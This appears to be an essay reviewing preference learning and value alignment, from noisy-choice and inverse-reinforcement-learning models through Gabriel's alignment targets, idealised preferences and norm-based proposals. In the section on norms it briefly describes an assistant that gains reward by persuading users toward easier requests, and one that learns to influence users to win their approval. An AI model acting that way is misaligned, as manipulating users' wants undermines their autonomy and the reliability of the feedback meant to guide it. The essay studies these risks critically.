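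A more psychological model has the same difficulty. Suppose someone pays $2 for a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million, and so is worth $1 on average. A network like those of Peterson and colleagues might fit the purchase by treating the chance as three in a million, making the ticket seem worth $3. Another model could use the correct probability and add $2 for the pleasure of imagining a win. Both models predict the purchase, but the purchase is a mistake only if the first model is right.

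New choices could help show why someone buys lottery tickets. Someone who buys for the pleasure of imagining a win might lose interest in a ticket that pays out instantly, and someone who misjudges the odds might stop buying after seeing how rarely such tickets win. But designing an assistant to treat the later choice as correct requires assuming that people choose better when they are informed. That assumption is very reasonable for lottery odds, and a network wouldn't learn it from training to predict more choices, because the training rewards predicting a mistake as much as predicting a good decision.

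### Assuming less than near-optimal behaviour

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) weakens the premise that people already act almost as well as they can. It allows a person's behaviour to change over time, as when someone tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers. Their early choices then reflect ignorance as well as taste.

If the person has no regret in the long run, an observer can do nearly as well as the person by simply guessing that the most recent choice was the best one. But the observer cannot learn how the person ranks the other options. Someone who picks the same film genre every time could be choosing sensibly whether they find the other genres worthless or just as good.

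If the person instead chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that approach the truth, the observer can infer their preferences from how often they make each choice overall. Early mistakes matter less as the record grows. If the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the average error falls tenfold between 100 choices and 10,000. The guarantee is weak for options that the person rarely tries, and the result is a proof about idealised learners, with no experiment on people. It also assumes that the person is discovering a fixed taste, so it doesn't cover someone whose taste in films changes because of what they watch.

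In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use no formula for errors. Instead, someone sets a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour may fall short of the best. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their own limit.

Suppose the rewards for a pastry, soup and fruit add up to 1, and Sam always buys the pastry. If the reward for Sam's choice is at most 0.1 below the best, the rewards cannot be 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, because the pastry would be 0.5 below the soup. If a colleague with the same tastes and the same limit always buys soup, the rewards cannot be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 either. The rewards for the pastry and soup must then be within 0.1 of each other, and the reward for fruit can be at most 0.1 higher than either.

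Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to assign high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did most often, including their detours. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A small language model trained with the new method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

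These are large improvements, but they depend heavily on the declared limits. If a limit is too tight, the method may discard the true reward, and if it is too loose, it excludes very little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. Even correct limits leave many possible rewards, including one that gives everything the same value, so the method picks the reward that most favours the demonstrators' behaviour over some much worse behaviour. All the demonstrators must also want the same thing. If Sam's colleague simply prefers soup, combining their choices gives a reward that matches neither person's preferences.

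A person may also be reliable about one part of a task and careless about another, which a single β cannot represent. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The teacher keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or may be too busy with the cup to think about it.

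Merker and colleagues give each feature its own reliability, so the demonstrations depend on the reliability multiplied by the feature's weight in the reward. The demonstrations alone can't separate the two, just as Sam's purchases can't separate β from the strength of Sam's preference. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the teacher were paying attention to them. It then tells the teacher which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account.

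Merker and colleagues tried this with 12 people and a real robot arm. After the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The reward got worse by 0.018 when people received no guidance, and by 0.016 when they only watched the robot's current behaviour. The differences were statistically clear but small. Everyone had been told beforehand that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. The study therefore supports the claim that a specific question helps people to teach, but it doesn't test whether the robot can discover that someone is indifferent to the laptop.

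Asking people still relies on the assumption that they attend to a feature when someone draws their attention to it. That seems safer than assuming they give everything equal care, and it is much easier to check.

### What are people comparing?

A choice model can also be wrong about what people are judging. Developers who ask annotators to compare two short clips of behaviour usually assume that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Brad Knox and colleagues, in "Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" (2022), propose that people instead judge the quality of the decisions, and so prefer the clip with less regret. Regret is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available from the same starting point, taking account of where the clip ends.

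Suppose one clip shows Sam joining the queue and stops there, and another shows Sam walking on to work. The rewards in the clips sum to −0.1 and 0 respectively, so an annotator who compares these sums should slightly favour walking on. But joining the queue is the best decision because it puts Sam in a position to get a pastry, so its regret is 0, while walking on has a regret of 0.8. With β at 1, an annotator who compares regrets picks the queue 69% of the time, and one who compares sums picks it 48% of the time.

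Now suppose the annotator compares regrets but the developer assumes they compare sums. The developer will conclude that joining the queue is itself worth 0.8 more than walking on. A system trained on that conclusion would send Sam to join even a hopeless queue.

Knox and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons, the regret model can recover a reward whose best policies are correct in cases where the standard model cannot. They also collected people's preferences in a simple delivery game, and the regret model predicted them better. But the regret model makes the strong assumption that annotators know the best thing to do from every starting point, which they need to know to compare regrets exactly. If they wrongly believe that the pastries have sold out, they will judge the queue clip to be the worse decision, and the developer will again learn the wrong reward.

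In "Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF", Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's comparisons of clips fit a preference model, rather than change the model to fit people. In three studies, they showed people the sums or regrets that a model uses, trained people to follow a particular model, or changed the wording of the question. All three measures brought people's answers significantly closer to the chosen model. The researchers intend to change only how people express what they want, not what they want.

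A developer who wants judgements about decisions can sensibly ask which clip shows the better decision, so that annotators don't have to guess what "better" means. Displaying the sums or regrets is harder in practice, because calculating them requires knowing the reward function. The researchers knew it because they had set the game's rewards themselves, but a developer collects preferences in order to learn it.

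If annotators follow the regret model because a developer trained them to, the model's good fit is no longer evidence that people naturally judge this way. Such training does little harm in a delivery game with agreed rewards. It is riskier when annotators compare two answers about euthanasia, because on Kanwal and Tran's account people may partly form their preferences while answering. A developer who teaches them how to answer could then influence the preferences that the system is supposed to learn.

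## Which preferences should count: actual, idealised, or none

Even if an assistant knew Sam's preferences exactly, including those Sam has never acted on, it would still need a reason to satisfy them. Sam may want things that are bad for Sam or unfair to others.

### Six things an assistant could follow

Gabriel distinguishes six targets people may have in mind when they talk about aligning an AI system. The table applies them to an assistant that Sam has told to order a pastry every morning.

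| Target | What the assistant does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Orders a pastry every morning, even when Sam is abroad | Sam didn't mean that |
| Expressed intentions | Orders one on each workday | Sam's plan may rest on a mistake |
| Revealed preferences | Orders one when Sam would usually buy one | Sam may usually be giving in to temptation |
| Informed preferences | Orders what Sam would want after learning the facts and reasoning well | Nobody has observed that version of Sam |
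| Interests | Orders the breakfast that is best for Sam | Sam's gain may be someone else's loss |
| Values | Helps Sam within moral limits, such as not taking another customer's order | People disagree about the limits |

A good reason to follow Sam's actual preferences is that Sam has to live with the results and usually knows more about Sam's life than a designer does. A system that overrides them may be wrong too, and Sam may find its mistakes harder to correct. As a practical matter, Gabriel adds, choices provide observable data, and a system that has learned from them can react to a new situation without waiting for instructions.

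But he doubts that revealed preferences have much authority. Ignorance or addiction sometimes leads people to prefer what harms them. People also have preferences about other people's private lives, and a system that counted these automatically could restrict the freedom of anyone whose neighbours disapproved of them. Finally, people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Amartya Sen observed that someone who has had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation that a more fortunate person would not. A system that learned from both people's choices would offer the first person less.

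A defender of actual preferences could count only people's preferences about their own lives. This excludes the neighbours' disapproval but does not solve the problem of adaptation, where the preference is sincere and the person might repeat it in every survey.

Serving people's interests avoids that problem, because poor health or a lack of education is bad for people even if they have stopped hoping for better. Researchers can also study what makes lives go well without treating every choice as evidence of it. However, an assistant could not work out from general knowledge of human needs whether to book Sam a violin lesson or a football match. A person's interests also don't settle what a system should do when they conflict with other people's. Gabriel points out that stealing may be in someone's interest, and that a society might avoid violence by punishing an innocent person.

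He therefore favours values, by which he means people's beliefs about what is good or right. Even if there are moral facts, a designer can only give a system somebody's beliefs about them. A values-based approach can also combine the other targets. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle would let Sam choose freely unless the choice harmed another person.

It is difficult to decide whose beliefs to use. Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles, because even someone who had found the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone else. One possibility is to use principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. Another is to ask what principles people would choose if they did not know their social position or moral beliefs. A third is to combine people's views by voting or another procedure. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics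 that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what those principles required. For example, people can agree that a hiring system should be fair but disagree about whether fairness concerns its procedure or who gets the jobs.

### Preferences with the mistakes removed

The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential account of informed preferences in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977). He distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind. His theory also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. This was a moral judgement, because people can have such preferences without being misinformed.

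In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. Railton's account considers what the informed person would want for the actual one, because the two may want different things for themselves. For example, a fully informed reader would have no interest in a detective novel, already knowing who did it, but could still recommend it to their actual self.

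Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to humanity as a whole in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. The system would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without getting him the diamond.

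Extrapolation would also avoid fixing today's moral beliefs in place. A system that permanently served the values of a slave-owning society might have preserved slavery, whereas one that extrapolated those values might, depending on how it did so, have helped people see what was wrong with slavery.

Fred's case is easy because we know he wants the diamond and we know what he has got wrong. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that "full information" is a normative idea that preferences do not define. Full information about smoking might include a table of death rates, a film of a lung operation, or an account of how pleasant a cigarette can be after dinner. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1988 that presenting the same facts in different ways can produce different desires. Someone therefore has to decide which presentations correct Sam's preferences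 and which manipulate them.

Information and good reasoning may not remove harmful aims either. On David Hume's view, which Gabriel discusses, a person could know everything relevant and still pursue an end that hurts themselves or others. Other philosophers hold that reason also applies to ends, so it would be irrational to neglect one's health and friends to count blades of grass. But they disagree about which ends reason requires, so a designer who programmed one answer would be taking a side in that dispute.

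Yudkowsky replied that people's wishes should also govern the correction, so that the system extrapolates those wishes as people would want it to. *The Specification Trap* objects that people's preferences about how to resolve conflicts can themselves conflict. Resolving those conflicts requires further preferences, and the process either stops at an arbitrary point or never stops. The objection is convincing against a procedure that is supposed to need no premises, but a stopping point need not be troublingly arbitrary, since nearly everyone would accept some premises, such as that Fred should get the diamond.

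The order of the corrections can also change the result. Suppose Sam prefers a pastry to soup with strength 3, soup to fruit with strength 2, and fruit to a pastry with strength 1. The assistant plans to remove this cycle by deleting its weakest preference. It also plans to tell Sam something about the ingredients that will lower the pastry by 2 in every comparison.

If the assistant removes the cycle first, it deletes the preference for fruit over a pastry, leaving the order pastry, soup, fruit. The new information then cuts the pastry's lead over soup from 3 to 1, but the pastry stays on top. If the assistant gives the information first, the pastry's lead over soup falls to 1 and fruit's lead over the pastry rises to 3. The preference for a pastry over soup is now the weakest, and deleting it gives the order soup, fruit, pastry.

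In 1994, David Sobel raised a related difficulty with comparing ways of life by trying them. Someone who tries a quiet village life after years in a capital city will not experience it as a lifelong villager does, and trying them in the opposite order would create a different problem.

A defender can respond by keeping only the conclusions that every order supports. Both orders rank soup above fruit, so the assistant could rely on that and ask Sam about the pastry. This is sensible, but it becomes less useful as the number of corrections grows, since ten corrections can be applied in more than 3.6 million orders. Someone also has to choose which corrections to include.

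Modest idealisation seems easier to defend than complete idealisation. An assistant can tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated and see whether he still wants milk. To do this, it has to learn what Lonnie is trying to achieve, what he believes, and how his wants change when he learns more. Nobody can run the same test on a person who knows everything, or on humanity after another thousand years of thought.

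### Norms in place of preferences

If correcting preferences requires a standard from outside them, perhaps a system should follow that standard directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for something like this in four main steps.

1. A preference only orders options and does not include the person's reasons for the order.
2. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so their preferences can change with the context, other people's influence and further thought.
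3. When a person's preferences conflict or change, the preferences alone do not determine which of them a system should follow.
4. A system therefore needs a further standard, which the norms of its social role can supply.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate values, then weighs those values against one another where possible, and finally acts on the result, which may leave some options unranked. The first stage matters most when a system encounters new options. Suppose two people prefer film A to film B, one person because of its photography and the other because it is shorter. Although they share this preference, they will probably disagree about a beautiful film that lasts four hours.

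Idealised preferences can account for changes that come from learning, but the third step also covers changes that don't make anyone better informed. Someone might take up opera in order to come to love it, and their later taste would differ from the earlier one without correcting it. Serving whatever the person wants at the moment is also risky, because a system might make its task easier by changing what they want.

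Suppose an assistant completes 90% of requests for recipes and 50% of requests for legal help, and earns one point for each success. If it maximises its total, it has an incentive to persuade users to ask for recipes instead of legal help, because each switch gains it 0.4 points on average. Giving it a different reward function for each kind of request doesn't remove this incentive if it still maximises the sum of the rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing the assistant to have no preference between sequences of requests, while still trying to do each task well. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

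The norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose for a good assistant include admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, letting the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refusing to help harm other people. They think that current training already teaches such norms, although developers describe it as learning preferences. This seems right, since annotators often apply written guidelines. If so, replacing preferences with norms would be a smaller change in practice than in theory.

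Defenders of preferences can reply with Hausman's broader definition of preference, which already takes account of values and promises. They can also build a reward function from features such as honesty and health, so that it represents some of the person's reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a first approximation, but object that it assumes people can always weigh these values against each other. They also agree that reward functions work well for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

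An assistant would still have to learn what its user wants, just as a waiter who follows every norm of good service still has to take the order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, and treat preferences as evidence of people's values. They disagree with a moderate defender about what a system should do with that evidence.

Norms also need a source, and social norms can be oppressive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its norms, but what people will agree to depends partly on what they prefer. They answer that a limited agreement requires much less than a complete ranking of outcomes. For example, drivers can agree to keep to the left without agreeing on where to go. Where people have not agreed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would accept under suitable conditions. This raises the same difficulty as idealised preferences, because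 someone has to decide which conditions are suitable.

Maximising total utility and following norms can lead to different policies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. If 1,000 readers would each gain 1 unit of utility and 10 authors would each lose 50, the net gain would be 500, so a system that maximised the total would provide the stories. A norm that lets authors refuse would forbid providing them.

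Harsanyi proved that if every person and the system satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and have the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities. He thought the weights should be equal, because someone who had an equal chance of being anyone would count everyone equally. But neither the theorem nor people's choices determine the weights. If each author counted for more than twice as much as each reader, the total would favour the authors.

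### From what people do to what a system should do

Every proposal so far needs a premise about what a system ought to do, and if Hume was right, such a premise cannot be derived from facts alone. *The Specification Trap* applies his argument to preference training. An annotator may pick a response out of moral conviction, on a whim, after misreading the question, or to influence the model. The recorded choice is the same in each case, and the paper argues that more such records cannot show what the system ought to do.

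The argument combines a factual problem with a normative one. A developer can investigate whether the annotator misread the question by asking them or testing their understanding. But no survey alone can answer whether the system should follow a moral conviction that it has correctly identified.

Despite Hume's argument, data can still help us work out what an assistant should do. Suppose we accept that an assistant should help people get what they want when doing so harms nobody. If the assistant learns that Sam wants a pastry when hungry, that Sam is hungry, and that ordering one would harm nobody, it follows that the assistant should order one. The data supply every premise except the first. *The Specification Trap* is right that the first premise needs a different kind of support, but people may still have good reasons to accept it.

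The paper also argues that any fixed statement of values will become outdated as AI systems change the world. For example, a designer might tell an assistant to get the user's explicit approval before it acts. If users come to trust the assistant deeply, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, so requiring approval protects them less. Retraining on newer data helps, but the paper objects that each round produces another fixed target. It argues instead for a system whose values develop through continuing interaction, but leaves open whether anyone can build one.

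Continuing revision would also need a standard for distinguishing improvements in users' judgement from effects of the assistant's own persuasion. A change in users' answers is not enough to tell which has occurred. Without such a standard, an assistant that learns from users' approval will learn to influence them more if its influence increases that approval.

Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, object to observed preferences on statistical grounds. The people who answer may differ from those the system will serve, and some may refuse sensitive questions. Others tend to agree with whatever a question suggests or to choose the first option on a list. These biases do not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose two responses are equally good, but annotators choose whichever comes first 55% of the time. If a developer always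 shows response A first, an estimate from 100 comparisons will be uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. With 10,000 comparisons, the uncertainty falls to about half a point, and the developer becomes wrongly confident that A is better.

A developer can remove this bias by randomising the order, provided they assume that order should not affect the result. Rodemann and colleagues regard such assumptions as the prescriptive part of good statistics and want developers to state them. A harder problem they describe is that people react to being studied. If users' earlier conversations with a language model shape their standards for good answers, the next round of feedback will partly measure the model's influence.

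One proposal is to align systems with explicit axioms where possible, on the grounds that people are better at recognising rational principles than at following them. The main example is transitivity. A method by Jansen and colleagues skips any question whose answer transitivity already implies and records the implied answer.

This saves time and guarantees a consistent ranking, but it prevents the system from finding evidence against the ranking. For example, the system would have missed the cycle in the choices of Tversky's first student. Tversky's students were confident that their preferences were transitive, which supports treating their cycles as errors, but their confidence doesn't show which choices to give up.

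Rodemann and colleagues support their case with text from GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019. They compared two methods of selecting each next word, DoubleExp and contrastive search. DoubleExp's text was statistically closer to human writing, scoring 87.2 against 82.8 on a measure of resemblance. Contrastive search scored higher on a measure that rewards coherence and penalises repetition, and human evaluators favoured it for coherence in 66% of cases and for fluency in 59%.

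The result shows that imitating human writing is not always the best way to produce writing that people like. It is weaker evidence for preferring axioms to observation, because the study uses one kind of human data, evaluators' judgements of which text is better, to correct another, samples of human writing.

Researchers often leave their normative premises unstated. Smart and colleagues found that 91% of the 94 alignment papers they reviewed did not identify a specific group whose values a system should follow, while 90% treated values as measurable. Only 9% based values on principles. Just 29 papers reported how many people rated responses, although some of the others used language models as raters. They classified 66% of the papers' conceptions of values as "thin", meaning detached from their social setting, and 3% as "thick". This classification deserves less weight because pairs of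 readers agreed on it only 53% of the time.

### Other places to start

Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, which would represent people's reasons and relationships as well as their rankings. In their example, a person joins a social network for meaningful connection. The network measures the person's engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue, so none of these measures captures the person's original aim. A thick model would represent what the person means by connection, which would make it harder to mistake compulsive scrolling for friendship.

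They compare such a model to a grammar. It would limit what can count as a value without determining which values people should hold, just as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone should say. They also argue that designers cannot avoid a theory of value by asking about preferences, because designers have to choose which comparisons to ask for. To find out whether Sam values integrity, for example, a designer must already know that choices between honesty and kindness are relevant.

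The comparison with grammar makes the proposal sound more neutral than it is. Linguists can check a grammar against what speakers say, but people disagree about whether national pride or obedience is a legitimate value or the result of social pressure. Edelman and colleagues want to include what most people would recognise as values. This standard is partly empirical, and it could exclude a minority's convictions. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical. Even a successful model would have to learn which values Sam holds and how Sam applies them. It would also need to account for ordinary tastes, since Sam's liking for pastries is not a value in Edelman and colleagues' sense but still matters when choosing breakfast.

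Evolutionary psychology, which explains mental traits by the problems they helped our ancestors solve, offers a different starting point. In "Mammalian Value Systems" (2016), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay drew on research into the emotions people share with other mammals and proposed treating human values as the product of these emotional systems, human cognition and thousands of years of culture. An AI system built on this idea could start with the expectation that people care about their children and seek company, and would need less data to confirm it.

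This approach can supply initial guesses, but the problem of separating wants from errors remains. Natural selection acts on what animals do, so it would not distinguish a pastry lover from a pastry hater who behaved identically. Researchers have to assume that activity in certain emotional systems represents wanting. Evolution also explains tendencies that many people reject in themselves, such as hostility to outsiders. Sweet food was once scarce and valuable, which may explain why Sam craves sugar but not whether an assistant should satisfy the craving. The assistant would still have to learn how Sam differs from other people and what Sam's culture has added.

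Kanwal and Tran argue that people form some preferences while being asked about them. If so, there may be no earlier answer for the system to discover, and its designer has to judge the conversation as well as the result. For example, an assistant could ask Sam about breakfast in several ways on different days and check whether the answers agree. If Sam wants soup when the assistant mentions health and a pastry when it mentions pleasure, the assistant has learned how its questions affect Sam, but not which question it should ask.
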